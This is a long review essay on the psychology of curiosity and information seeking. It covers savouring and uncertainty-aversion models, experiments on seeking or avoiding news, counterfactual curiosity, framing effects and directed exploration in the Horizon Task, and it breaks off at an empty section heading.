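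However, under this simplified formula, people have no reason to want news. Suppose that looking forward to a sure 20 cents gives a person 0.2 units of pleasure a second. If she has an even chance of winning it and waits 18 seconds without news, she gets half that pleasure, or 1.8 units in total. Learning the result at the start gives her 3.6 units if she has won and none if she has not, which also averages 1.8. Stronger dread does not change this, because she feels it at half strength for certain without news, or at full strength half the time with it. If people seek news to savour a coming prize, looking forward to a sure prize must be more than twice as enjoyable as looking forward to an even chance of it.

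Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016) propose in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* that surprise intensifies the anticipation that follows it. When someone with an even chance of winning 20 cents learns that she has won, the news is 10 cents better than she expected. This gap is called a reward prediction error, and they suggest that it makes her savour the prize more. If she learns that she has lost, she has nothing to savour.

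In a simple version of this idea, the pleasure per cent per second is a + b × |prediction error|. The two choices then compare as follows:

Late news: 10 × a × T

Early news: ½ × 20 × (a + 10b) × T = 10aT + 100bT

Early news is worth an extra 100bT, an amount that grows with the wait. In their experiments, Iigaya and colleagues found that people preferred advance information more strongly when they had to wait longer for the reward. If the lottery can only bring a loss of 20 cents or nothing, early news instead adds 100bT of dread, so she should avoid it.

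### Questions that hold attention

Nobody savours or dreads the answer to a riddle, yet people want to know it. In 1994, Loewenstein proposed that curiosity arises when a person notices a gap between what she knows and what she would like to know. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, build on this idea with a model in which a person's utility depends on her beliefs and on how much attention she pays to them. Her desire for an answer has three parts:

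Desire for information = instrumental value + curiosity + motivated attention

A person's curiosity about a question is the attention she already gives it, multiplied by the entropy she expects the answer to remove. So she may be more curious about one question than another that is equally uncertain. For example, if two football matches are both level in extra time, she will probably be more curious about the one she has watched from the start.

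Motivated attention reflects how an answer changes what she thinks about:

Motivated attention = Σ P(answer) × [u(new belief, new attention) − u(new belief, old attention)]

News is surprising, so it draws people's attention to what they have just learned. A good result then feels better than it did when they only suspected it, and a bad one feels worse. An employee who expects a glowing review wants to open it both because she is curious and because she will enjoy dwelling on it. One who expects a poor review is also curious, but wants to avoid the pain of dwelling on it.

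Golman and colleagues tested the model in five online experiments with 2,361 people. In the first, participants could win $2 by solving three picture puzzles, the last of which was hard. For one group, the first two were easy, so the last puzzle was usually the only one that kept them from winning. For a second group, the first two were also hard. After learning that they had not won, participants could click a button repeatedly to reveal the answer to the last puzzle, but they didn't know how many clicks it would take.

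Among people who had failed the last puzzle, the first group clicked an average of 5.7 times and the second 4.3. The answer appeared after ten clicks, and 25% of the first group and 14% of the second got that far. Only 7% of people across both groups refused to click. The answer was equally useless to everyone by then, so the difference suggests that people remain curious about a question that has recently mattered to them. Missing a prize by one puzzle may also have been more frustrating, which could have made people want to see what they had got wrong.

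In the second experiment, people had to click five times to see the answer. They clicked 4.3 times on average when they could do so immediately after the puzzles, and 3.2 times when they could do so a day later. They were just as uncertain a day later, but they were presumably thinking about the puzzles less.

In the other experiments, participants took a test of reading emotions from photographs of faces. To see their score, they had to do three minutes of dull, unpaid work. When a good score earned a $1 bonus, 47% started the work, compared with 34% when it earned 5 cents. Participants would learn whether they had won the bonus even if they refused the work, so those who did it were working only to learn their exact score and ranking. In a version with no bonus, 46% started when the offer came within 15 minutes and 37% when it came a day later. That difference was not statistically significant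 overall, but it was among people who responded within an hour.

A formula based only on entropy cannot explain why the bonus mattered or why people lost interest overnight. Attention could explain both, but Golman and colleagues did not measure attention directly. They assumed that larger stakes and shorter delays would increase it.

### Do people want news more when the wait is longer?

*Do you want to know a secret?* (Embrey, Liew and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people seek news to savour it or because they dislike uncertainty, using an early version of the choice between Find Out Now and Keep It Secret. The wait varied from 1 to 80 seconds, and participants always got the outcome at the end. If people seek news to savour it, their interest should rise as the wait gets longer and then fall, because models of savouring also discount distant rewards. They should also avoid bad news.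 If they dislike uncertainty, they should want both good and bad news more as the wait gets longer.

In the first experiment, 40 students won or lost small amounts of money. They chose to learn the outcome early 63% of the time, with no detectable difference between wins and losses or between short and long waits. Students who wanted early news of wins also tended to want early news of losses (a correlation of 0.74).

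The researchers suspected that points and money might be too abstract, so they ran a second experiment with outcomes that people would experience on the spot. One group of 49 people waited to see whether a machine would give them a chocolate. Another group of 51 waited to see whether they would hear ten seconds of screeching microphone feedback. The table gives the share of choices for early news:

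| Outcome | 1-second wait | 2-second wait | 40-second wait | 80-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate or nothing | 45% | 43% | 70% | 72% |
| Unpleasant noise or silence | 52% | 51% | 73% | 74% |

The longer people had to wait for the chocolate or the noise, the more they wanted news of it, and their interest did not fade even at 80 seconds. They wanted to know about the noise as much as about the chocolate, although the model of Iigaya and colleagues predicts that people avoid news of the noise. An undiscounted reward for information gain explains the results no better, because it predicts an even split at every delay.

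These results favour uncertainty aversion, but not a fixed penalty for each second of uncertainty. With a fixed penalty, interest in early news about money would also have grown with the wait, and it did not. Interest in early news about chocolate and noise hardly rose between 40 and 80 seconds, although people who already chose early news every time could not choose it more often. Embrey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer wait might also have revealed the fading that models of savouring predict.

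A later paper, *Comparing Anticipation and Uncertainty-Penalty Accounts of Noninstrumental Information Seeking* (2022), compared three formal models in three experiments with various outcomes. Interest in news stayed level or rose as the delay grew, and it barely depended on whether the outcome was good or bad. The uncertainty-aversion model predicted these patterns best.

### Which prize do people want to know about?

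Someone who dislikes uncertainty should first ask about whatever makes her most uncertain. A team at Columbia University tested this in 2019 by showing people two lotteries at a time. The computer drew one prize from each and added both to the payoff for that round. Participants chose which one of the two prizes to see, and their choice did not affect what they won. The analysis covered 257 people who played for gains, 140 of whom also played a version with losses.

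In every pair, one lottery's possible prizes were more spread out than the other's. For most participants, the wide lottery had a variance of 3,200 and the narrow one 800. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variances of independent prizes add up.) Looking at the wide lottery's prize therefore left a variance of 800 in the total, while looking at the narrow one's left 3,200. The average size of the prizes doesn't affect these variances. The researchers showed that Kreps and Porteus's model and Iigaya and colleagues' model both predict that people will ignore the average size.

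In the gains version, most participants (185 of 257) significantly favoured the lottery with the higher average prize. Uncertainty mattered too, and about half of all participants favoured both the higher average and the wider spread. In the losses version, people leaned towards the lottery with the smaller average loss, though less strongly and less consistently, so they were probably not just drawn to large numbers.

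The researchers explain why large prizes make people keener to look by assuming that people savour each prize separately, and savour a prize they are sure to get disproportionately more than one they might get. Suppose, for example, that savouring is proportional to the size of a prize times the square of its probability. One lottery pays 200 or 400 points with equal chances, and another pays nothing or 200, also with equal chances. Before looking, a person gets 150 units of savouring from the first and 50 from the second. After looking, she gets 300 and 100 on average. Looking therefore adds 150 units for the first lottery and only 50 for the second, even though the prizes are 200 points apart in both.

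The results also cast doubt on entropy as a measure of the uncertainty people want to reduce. Each lottery had five equally likely prizes, so seeing either prize left the same 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the other. A person who wanted to minimise entropy would have had no reason to prefer seeing the wide lottery's prize. The spread of payouts also fit the online results of Bromberg-Martin and colleagues better than entropy did.

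In the main task, participants had to look at one prize or the other and gave up nothing to do so, so even a slight preference could determine the choice. In a separate task, participants could give up points to learn a prize in advance, and they were willing to give up a small but statistically significant amount. The main task is therefore better evidence about which news people prefer than about how much they want it.

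### Avoiding bad news

Participants in the Columbia experiment could not refuse to look at both prizes, but in everyday life people often refuse information. Golman and colleagues describe patients who turn down free medical tests and investors who check their portfolios when markets are up but not when they are down. If people disliked uncertainty and had no other feelings about news, they would never turn down free information.

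van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity or savouring?*, asked whether people lose their curiosity when the news can only be bad. They showed participants a vase of red and blue marbles, with each colour worth a different amount. The computer drew one marble, and participants won or lost that amount whether or not they saw the result. In three experiments with about 33 people each, participants rated their curiosity from 1 to 4. In a fourth, 34 people could see the result only if they waited another 3 to 6 seconds.

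Greater uncertainty made people more curious about both gains and losses. If they had wanted only good news, it should have made them less curious about losses. They were also more curious about gains than losses, whatever the uncertainty. In the fourth experiment, participants waited to see the result in 55% of rounds with gains and 36% of rounds with losses. They waited more often when the expected gain was larger and less often when the expected loss was larger.

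Van Lieshout and colleagues conclude that a drive to reduce uncertainty and a preference for good news work separately. The evidence for this is fairly good. One of the three rating experiments suggested that uncertainty had a stronger effect for gains than for losses, but a second analysis of the same data did not support this, and the other experiments found no such difference. The size of the gain or loss affected the ratings less consistently. The fourth experiment does not establish that anybody wanted to avoid news of a loss, because people who would not wait for it may just have found it uninteresting.

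Paying to stay ignorant would be better evidence that people avoid information. Van Lieshout and colleagues cite a 2018 study by the neuroscientist Caroline Charpentier and others in which participants paid to learn about gains and to remain ignorant about losses. A dislike of uncertainty cannot explain why people would pay to remain uncertain about losses.

In their fifth experiment, Golman and colleagues gave people an easy or a hard version of the face-reading test. They then showed each person the average score of earlier participants and two possible scores, one of which was the person's own. People could find out which score was theirs by doing the three minutes of unpaid work. Of those whose possible scores were both above average, 60% finished the work, compared with 54% of those with one score above average and one below, and 39% of those with both below. Expecting bad news reduced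 people's curiosity but did not remove it, though people who had just struggled through a hard test may also have been less willing to do more unpaid work.

Several of the models have trouble explaining why people avoid information. Golman and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler that many theories that explain why someone avoids information when she expects the worst also predict that she will avoid it when she expects the best. In Kreps and Porteus's model, for example, if W curves the same way throughout, a person wants early news of everything or of nothing. Models that subtract a penalty for uncertainty never predict avoidance. The savouring model of Iigaya and colleagues predicts too much avoidance, since people did want to know about the noise. Liew and Newell, in *Invariant information preferences across reward valence and magnitude*, observe that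 most theories predict that people will seek news of gains and avoid news of losses.

The experiments may disagree about avoidance because ignorance is more attractive when it can last. Embrey and colleagues' participants were going to hear the noise anyway, so refusing the news only delayed finding out by up to 80 seconds. In van Lieshout and colleagues' task, people who refused never saw the result of that round. The attention model fits this explanation, because a person can hope to stop thinking about a loss she never sees, but not about a noise she is about to hear. No experiment here varied whether people eventually found out while keeping the outcome the same, so the explanation remains a guess.

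### Which accounts survive?

No single motive explains all of these choices. People who pay for a lottery result that they will see in a few seconds want more than the information, unless they heavily discount the future. People who click to see the answer to a riddle have nothing to savour, and people who pay to stay ignorant of a loss are not trying to end their uncertainty. Kreps and Porteus's model can describe a person who likes to know early, but it does not explain why she would rather look at the larger of two equally uncertain prizes.

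The evidence best fits at least two motives. People want to reduce their uncertainty, especially when the possible outcomes are far apart, and they prefer learning about good outcomes to learning about bad ones. The mix of motives differs between people. In the Columbia experiment, for example, 43 people responded only to the spread of the prizes and 45 only to their average size. Uncertainty aversion and savouring are therefore each part of the explanation, but neither is all of it.

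The attention model includes both motives and explains why people care more about recent and important questions. It is the most complete of the four accounts, but also the hardest to prove wrong. When news is likely to be bad, curiosity leads people to look and motivated attention leads them to avoid looking, so the model is consistent with either choice. A stricter test would measure a person's attention before offering her the information, and use that measurement to predict her choice.

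These accounts also don't settle whether information is an end in itself. Someone who pays for a result to relieve her discomfort, or to enjoy looking forward to a prize, may want it only for the feeling it brings. If she would stop caring about the result once a pill had ended her discomfort, she wants relief for its own sake. If she would still want to know the result, she wants the information at least partly for its own sake.

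## Do people stand by these choices?

A smoker who is trying to quit may buy a packet of cigarettes on the way home and regret it the next day. Her purchase shows that she wanted to smoke, but it doesn't reflect her considered view. People who pay for useless information might also regret their choice, or they might be like people who buy tickets to sad films, who know what they are getting and are glad they went.

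### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish wanting a reward from liking it. Wanting, which they call incentive salience, is the pull a person feels towards something when a cue reminds her of it. Liking is the pleasure she feels when she gets it. People usually want what they like, but someone with an addiction may go to great lengths for a drug she hardly enjoys.

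FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama (2020), in *The seductive lure of curiosity*, apply the distinction between wanting and liking to information. They propose that a person who notices a gap in her knowledge estimates how useful or pleasant the answer would be, and also feels an urge to find out that does not depend on that estimate. Because she has to choose before she gets the answer, her choice can reflect the urge and her expectations, but not how much she will actually enjoy the answer. She may therefore want an answer that she turns out not to like.

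If there is such a pull, it should be strongest when people can have the information immediately. FitzGibbon and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologists Justin Kruger and Matt Evans that fit this. People were more eager to get unpleasant information when it was available at once than when it would come later, and more eager to get it for themselves than for someone else. Someone who would spare a friend bad news but looks at her own may be acting against her better judgement.

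However, people can dislike information without regretting that they sought it. A patient may feel terrible when she hears a diagnosis and still be glad she asked. Measuring people's mood is therefore not enough to show whether they stand by their curiosity. It also helps to know whether they choose differently after thinking about the consequences, and whether they think the answer was worth having.

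### Clicking to find out

Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, gave 54 students ten joke pens to play with while they waited for what they thought was the real experiment. Some pens gave an electric shock when clicked. Half the students saw coloured stickers that marked five pens as live and five as harmless. The others saw ten pens with identical stickers and knew only that some were live. On average, students who did not know which pens were live clicked about five, while those who knew clicked about two live pens and one harmless one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*.

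Half of the unmarked pens were live, so five clicks would give about two and a half shocks, compared with two for the students who could tell the pens apart. Uncertainty therefore led to many more clicks but, on these rounded figures, only slightly more shocks. Students who could tell the pens apart also clicked more live ones than harmless ones, perhaps because they wanted to know what a shock felt like. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), many people who had given themselves shocks told interviewers they had been curious, for example about how two shocks would differ.

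In another of Hsee and Ruan's experiments, students saw 48 buttons on a screen. Some were labelled as playing the sound of either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. Others showed a question mark and were equally likely to play either sound. Students who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, while those who saw mostly labelled buttons clicked 28. The students who saw mostly question marks also felt less happy afterwards, and students who clicked more felt worse.

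The last experiment comes closest to testing what people want on reflection. People online could click to reveal obscured pictures of insects such as cockroaches and centipedes. When they did not know which insect a picture hid, they clicked on more pictures and felt worse. But if they first had to predict how they would feel about their choice, they clicked on fewer and felt happier.

Some of these people apparently did not stand by their curiosity, since a moment's thought weakened it. However, they may have taken the question about feelings as a warning, and it concerned only one of the things they might care about. People asked instead to predict how much they would wonder about the hidden pictures might have clicked on more of them.

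### Risking a shock for an answer

In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) studied curiosity about magic tricks, a more interesting subject than whether a pen has a battery in it. Participants watched videos of professional magicians and rated from 1 to 7 how curious they were about the secret of each trick. A wheel then showed their chance of losing a gamble, which ranged from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6. If they accepted the gamble and won, they earned a token towards seeing the solution after the experiment. If they lost, they got a token towards a longer electric shock, set at a level that each person found uncomfortable but not painful. In other rounds, the prize was food, and participants had not eaten for at least two hours.

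In the first experiment, 32 people accepted more gambles when they were more curious about the trick and fewer when the risk of a shock was higher. The researchers found no sign that curiosity affected their decisions differently from appetite. A second experiment, with 29 people, tested whether curiosity made people too optimistic. Participants estimated their chance of winning before they decided, and their estimates followed the odds shown on the wheel whether or not they were curious.

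The researchers then scanned the brains of 61 people, about half of whom gambled for answers to trivia questions rather than explanations of magic tricks. When participants accepted a gamble, activity rose in the striatum, a region involved in motivation and reward, whether the prize was food or an answer. Lau and colleagues take this as support for incentive salience, though they note that the striatum has other functions. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* (Oosterwijk, Snoek and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern for images of death and violence. Activity in the striatum was higher when people chose to see such an image than when they had no choice, but the researchers found no difference once the image appeared. This might reflect wanting without liking, but activity in these regions is a poor measure of either.

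The gamblers turned down more gambles as the risk rose, and curiosity did not noticeably distort their view of the odds. Someone who had calmly decided that a solution was worth some risk of discomfort would do the same, so their choices do not look much like a compulsion.

It is harder to say whether participants would have regretted taking the risk, because nobody received a shock and so nobody could judge whether the answer was worth one. The risk probably felt real when they chose, since 89% of participants in the later experiments rated their expectation of a shock at 3 or more out of 5.

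### Looking at what might have been

People also seek information about opportunities they have already missed. FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021), in *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, studied this with a game in which players chose to pump up a balloon 1 to 12 times. Each pump earned points, but if players exceeded a hidden limit, the balloon burst and they got nothing. The computer picked a new limit at random for each balloon, from 0 to 12 pumps, and players were told this. After each round, they could find out the limit.

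Learning the limit is almost always bad news for a player whose balloon has survived. If she chose five pumps, the limit is equally likely to be any number from 5 to 12, so there is a 7 in 8 chance that she could have won more. On average, she has missed 3.5 pumps' worth of points.

The researchers ran five experiments with 30 people each and 60 rounds per person. The table shows how often people looked at the limit after a successful round.

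| Cost of looking | Share of successful rounds in which people looked |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| 5 points | 18% |
| Four seconds of rapid key presses (students) | 56% |
| Four seconds of rapid key presses (online, with a cash bonus) | 46% |
| A 5-second wait | 44% |

The five-point fee was only about 2% of a typical win, since five pumps earned about 250 points in an average round. It still seems to have put most people off finding out what they had missed, though comparisons are rough because different people took part in each experiment.

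Players felt worse after looking than after declining to look, and the more they had missed, the worse they felt. Occasionally they found they had pumped exactly the right number of times, which felt good but did not make them more likely to look in the next round.

Looking also affected what players did next. The worse they felt, the more they pumped the next balloon, which on average made it more likely to burst. The harm was very small, though. Players averaged about five pumps when six or seven would have earned the most, so pumping slightly more helped them and only larger increases hurt. Simulated players who adjusted to the limits they saw did not do meaningfully better than those who adjusted only to whether the balloon had burst.

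*Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with 38 people in a brain scanner, who had to wait up to six seconds if they looked. They looked after 52% of successful rounds. On a scale from −10 (worse) to 10 (better), they rated the change in their mood at −0.42 after looking and 0.47 after not looking. For every ten pumps they saw they had missed, they made about one extra pump in the next round. But their mood did not predict how much they pumped, so they may have been responding to the number they saw rather than to feeling bad.

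A cautious choice leaves more doubt about the limit than a bold one, but it did not make these players more likely to look. They were more likely to look when each pump was worth more. The researchers suggest that players may have wanted to check whether their choice had been reasonable, a motive many people would happily defend.

Checking one's judgement is useful only if there is another round to play. FitzGibbon and colleagues therefore ran a version with ten practice rounds and a single round for money, at 20 pence a pump. Of the 216 people who won, 71% waited an extra 30 seconds to see how much more they could have won. Someone who had won £1 with five pumps would have missed another 70 pence on average. The mood of those who looked fell by 113 points on a 400-point scale, compared with 21 points for those who declined. People chose whether to look, so the two groups may have differed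 in other ways. But mood fell further after bigger misses, and chance largely determined the size of a miss, so the information must have caused much of the drop.

The researchers call this feeling regret, but players regretted pumping too little and may not have regretted looking. *Counterfactual curiosity* (Fitzgibbon and Murayama, 2022) cites a study in which people rated regret as better than other negative emotions at stopping them from repeating mistakes. Someone who thinks of regret that way may accept a little of it to learn something, even if the lesson is no use in this game.

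Not looking can also be unpleasant. Fitzgibbon and Murayama describe experiments in which people sought painful information about missed opportunities because not knowing made them uncomfortable. In *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* (van Lieshout, de Lange and Cools, 2021), people waiting for lottery results were less happy when the result was more uncertain. A player who chooses not to look may keep wondering, and a mood rating taken a few seconds later would miss most of that.

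### Does the answer depend on the wording?

A considered preference for information should not change when the same offer is worded differently. *Loss aversion, the endowment effect, and gain-loss framing shape preferences* (Litovsky, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2022) tested this with useless but interesting facts, such as which US state forbids using other people's Netflix accounts. Participants saw each fact with the key detail missing, and the researchers honored every choice they made.

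The first study tested for loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The researchers offered 400 people a choice between learning three facts for certain and tossing a coin to learn either six or none. When they described the choice this way, 64% of people chose the coin toss. They told another group that they were already going to learn three facts, and that the coin toss would either add three more or take those three away. Only 44% of this group chose the toss, although the possible outcomes were the same.

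The second study, with 146 people, tested for the endowment effect, in which people value something more once they think of it as theirs. Participants chose between a set of three facts and a different set of four. The smaller set was chosen by 46% of those who simply picked between the two, compared with 68% of those who were first told they were on course to learn the three facts. Some may have taken that message as a recommendation, but the researchers had picked the facts at random, so the message gave no good reason to prefer the smaller set.

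In the third study, 601 people chose between seeing one of three facts for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of seeing them all. Some read the same choice worded as blacking out two facts for certain or taking a two-in-three chance of blacking out all three. The odds of gambling were about 2.8 times as high with this wording. The effect was clear for facts about national customs and foreign languages, but not statistically significant for facts about state laws on their own.

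In the first study, the wording alone changed the choice of about one person in five. Such a person could stand by at most one of the two choices after comparing the descriptions side by side. Any price researchers measure for a piece of information therefore depends partly on how they present it.

But people are just as inconsistent about other things. Psychologists first documented loss aversion and framing effects with money, household goods and human lives, and those effects don't mean that people don't want money or don't care whether others live. Litovsky and colleagues see the results as a sign that people treat facts like possessions. A person who takes a gamble to avoid losing a fact presumably wants the fact. This inconsistency makes it hard to say how much people want useless information, but it gives little reason to doubt that they want it.

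### Are people satisfied with the answers?

To find out whether people enjoy satisfying their curiosity, researchers have to ask them after the information arrives. In *Curiosity and Reward*, Marvin and Shohamy (2016) did this with 81 people and 69 trivia questions, such as "Which poisonous snake smells like fresh cut cucumbers?" For each question, participants could say they knew the answer, skip it, or wait 10 to 30 seconds to see it. Skipping did not let them leave sooner, because the session always lasted an hour. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how curious they had been about each question and how satisfied they were with the answer.

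About a week later, 65 of them took a memory test. They remembered 75% of the answers they had waited for, and were more likely to remember an answer if they had been more curious about it or if it had satisfied them more than they expected. The odds of remembering an answer were 1.26 times as high for each extra point of curiosity, and 1.19 times as high for each point by which satisfaction exceeded curiosity.

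These two figures overlap. When two answers are equally satisfying, the one people were a point more curious about has a one-point smaller gap between satisfaction and curiosity, so the odds of remembering it are only about 1.26 ÷ 1.19 = 1.06 times as high. Memory therefore depended more on how satisfying the answer was than on how curious people had been. But people rated their curiosity only after the trivia task, so a good answer may have affected how curious they remembered being.

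Someone who still remembers a satisfying answer a week later has gained something lasting, which is hard to say of someone who chose to hear fingernails on a chalkboard. The answer may also prove useful one day. But she can be satisfied with it and still not think it was worth a 30-second wait. Curiosity can also reduce people's enjoyment of good news without their noticing. *Psychological uncertainty in human experience and behavior* (2026) reviews findings that uncertainty can prolong the pleasure of a good event, such as winning an unknown prize. Someone who rushes to find out what she has won may cut that pleasure short.

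### Which choices do people endorse?

The evidence that people stand by their choices is strongest when they seek answers to questions that interest them. They weigh the answers against real risks, and they remember the more satisfying answers better. People probably also stand by their choice to learn a lottery result early. The card players in Melbourne might have bought less early news over a session if they had come to think it a waste of money, but they did not significantly cut back. Repetition is weak evidence, though, since people also repeat habits they would like to break.

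People are most likely to regret exposing themselves to something unpleasant just to see what it is. The insect pictures made people feel worse, and people looked at fewer of them when they first thought about how they would feel. Dwelling on a loss that nobody can undo may be another example. Fitzgibbon and Murayama cite interviews with parents whose infants had died suddenly, in which 76% said that in the weeks afterwards they had imagined how things could have gone differently. These thoughts may help some parents make sense of what happened, but they can also be very distressing.

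Curiosity about smaller missed opportunities is harder to classify, because players felt worse after looking but may have been glad to know. Researchers could learn more by letting players decide, before the first balloon, whether to hide the limits for the whole game. A player who would look after most rounds but chooses in advance to hide the limits is treating her curiosity as a temptation. If she keeps the option to look, knowing it will make her feel worse, she probably stands by her curiosity.

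## Do people stop exploring when it no longer pays?

A tourist on the first night of a long holiday has good reason to try an unfamiliar restaurant, because if she likes it she can go back on later nights. On the last night she has much less reason to try one. If people explore only to make better choices later, they should explore most when they have many choices ahead of them and stop when they have none. Psychologists have tested this with slot machines, where people on average do stop, and with a maze of pictures, where some people keep going.

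### One choice left or six

Wang and Wilson looked for hidden causes of random exploration using the Horizon Task, which Wilson, Geana and colleagues introduced in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). The task has two slot machines that pay 1 to 100 points. Each machine's payouts vary around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and one average is 4 to 30 points higher than the other.

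In each game, a player first makes four plays on machines chosen for her. In some games these plays leave one machine less familiar than the other, and in others they leave both equally familiar. She then gets either one free choice or six, and the screen shows her how many from the start. The researchers compare only the first free choice. Up to that point, the short and long games differ only in how many plays remain, so a difference in what she chooses must come from what she expects to do afterwards.

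Dictating the early plays also solves a problem that arises when people choose freely throughout. They return to a machine that pays well and so learn more about it, so the machine they know less about is usually the one that has paid less. If a player then tries that machine, a researcher can't tell whether the player wanted information or made a mistake.

To measure exploration in points, the researchers use a version of the softmax choice rule. If A is the less familiar machine, the probability of choosing it is:

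P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B) + α)/σ))

R is the average payout the player has seen from each machine, and α is the information bonus. If α is 5, she is equally likely to pick either machine when the less familiar one has paid 5 points less on average. The decision noise σ is the inverse of choice sensitivity (1/β), so her choices follow the payouts less closely as σ increases. The full rule also allows for a preference for the left or right machine.

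Wilson's team tested 31 Princeton students and analysed the choices of 30. The information bonus was higher with six choices left than with one for 25 of the 30, and decision noise was higher for 28. With six choices left, students picked the less familiar machine half the time when it had paid 8 points less.

Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking*, repeated the task with 416 people in Arizona and found these averages:

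| | One choice left | Six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Information bonus | −0.7 points | 5.5 points |
| Decision noise, one machine less familiar | 5.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Decision noise, machines equally familiar | 4.4 points | 7.6 points |

If the less familiar machine has paid 5 points less than the other, a player with these average values would choose it 24% of the time with one choice left and 52% with six. Most of that increase comes from the bonus, since the extra noise alone would raise the figure only to 32%. If the machines are equally familiar and one has paid 8 points less, the same player would choose the worse one 14% of the time with one choice left and 26% with six.

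People also came fairly close to the right amount of directed exploration. Smith and colleagues estimated that players chose the better machine most often if their bonus was near zero with one choice left and about 6.8 points with six. The Princeton students' bonuses were somewhat larger than ideal. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* reports a similar shift in young people picking apples. When they could pick six in a row, they started with less familiar trees more often, even when this meant a lower expected value.

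### The last choice

With one choice left, the average bonus in Arizona was slightly below zero (95% confidence interval roughly −1.6 to 0.1 points). So on average, people gave up no points to learn about the less familiar machine when they could not use what they learned.

But they could still have learned something. If a player starts with no idea what the machines pay, and has played one once and the other three times, another play of the first gives her 0.5 bits of information about its average payout. Another play of the second gives her about 0.2 bits. These amounts are the same whether the game ends there or continues. Someone who enjoyed gaining information for its own sake, whatever it was about, should therefore favour the less familiar machine even on her last play.

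This seems to conflict with the lottery experiments, in which people gave up about a sixth of their expected winnings for news they could not use. But that news was about their own winnings. In the Horizon Task, players see what they have won whichever machine they pick. Picking the less familiar one only gives them a better idea of the usual payout of a machine they will never play again, and few people are likely to wonder about that. The two results fit together if people want answers to questions that matter to them or already hold their attention, but have little interest in information in general.

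Alternatively, curiosity and caution may cancel out. A player who picks the less familiar machine is relying on a single past payout, and many people avoid options whose odds they cannot judge. If she would give up 2 points to satisfy her curiosity but also 2 points to avoid the unfamiliar, her bonus will be zero. Some evidence suggests that the bonus includes more than curiosity. In a version of the task where the machines took points away, 34 people favoured the less familiar machine more than they did when playing for gains, and the difference was similar whether they had one choice left or six. Curiosity about a machine's average does not obviously explain that difference, but people may expect unfamiliar machines to be less extreme than the payouts they have seen, which would make both losses and gains from those machines look smaller.

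The near-zero bonus is therefore only moderate evidence that people don't want useless information about the machines. The 6-point rise from the short game to the long game is much better evidence that people respond to how useful information will be, because a constant dislike of the unfamiliar would affect both games equally.

People also varied widely around the average. With one choice left, the bonus had a standard deviation of almost 9 points, although some of that spread must be measurement error, since each person played only 40 games of each length. Smith and colleagues also gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Those who solved more of them had bonuses closer to zero on the last choice (the correlation between puzzle score and the bonus's distance from zero was −0.27). This suggests that some people explore uselessly, or avoid the unfamiliar machine needlessly, because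 they have not thought it through. But the better puzzle solvers also made less noisy choices, so their bonuses could be measured more precisely, which could by itself bring the estimates closer to zero.

### Do people work out what information is worth?

A player might explore more in long games just because she feels she has time, without calculating anything. *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning* (Nussenbaum and Daw, 2024) tested this by making what people could learn independent of which option they chose.

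In the experiment, 163 adults were asked to pick the largest apples they could from two trees. After four dictated picks, three from one tree and one from the other, they had either one free pick or four. In half of the blocks, they saw only the apples they picked. In the other half, they also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree, so they received the same information whichever tree they chose. In those blocks, someone who explores only for information should choose the same way whether they have one free pick or four.

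Participants chose the less familiar tree less often when they could see both apples, but they still chose it more often with four picks left than with one. This effect was a little smaller than in the ordinary blocks, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

One explanation is that people learn more from the results of their own choices than from results they only see. An apple that participants only saw influenced their later choices about 77% as much as one they had picked. So picking from the less familiar tree could still teach them more, even though the screen showed both results. In line with this, the people who learned best from the apples they had not picked also showed the largest difference in exploration between the two kinds of block. Nussenbaum and Daw also allow that people may take more risks when they have more chances left, or may use the number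 of remaining picks as a simple cue for how much to explore.

If people do use such a cue, exploration still serves a purpose for them, even though they do not work out the value of information each time. The cue would mislead them in an unusual situation where having time left does not make exploring informative.

It is less clear that people choose more variably in long games on purpose. A player with six choices can correct a bad first choice, so she may take less care over it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, used response times to look for the cause. In their model, a person gathers noisy evidence about which machine is better and chooses once the evidence reaches a threshold. Her choices could become more variable if she lowered the threshold, and so decided on less evidence, or if she gave the difference in payouts less weight relative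 to the noise. Both changes produce the same pattern of choices but different response times.

Among 46 players, both the evidence threshold and the weight given to past payouts changed when more choices remained, but the weight had by far the larger effect. So players became more variable mainly because past payouts influenced their choices less, not because they settled for less evidence. They may have deliberately given past payouts less weight in order to try both machines, or they may not have bothered to compare the payouts closely, and response times can't show which.

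*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) provides better evidence that directed exploration itself responds to usefulness. Magnetic pulses suppressed activity in a region at the front of the brain while 25 people played. This reduced the information bonus by about 4.8 points when six choices remained. It had no clear effect on the bonus when one choice remained, or on decision noise in either case.

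Exploration also seems to fade within a game. Over the six free choices, Zajkowski and colleagues' players picked the less familiar machine less and less often, and the lower-paying machine too. People should explore less as their chances to use information run out, but the researchers interpret the decline cautiously. After the first free choice, the less familiar machine is usually also the lower-paying one, so players may have avoided it only because it paid less.

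### Novelty, surprise and information gain

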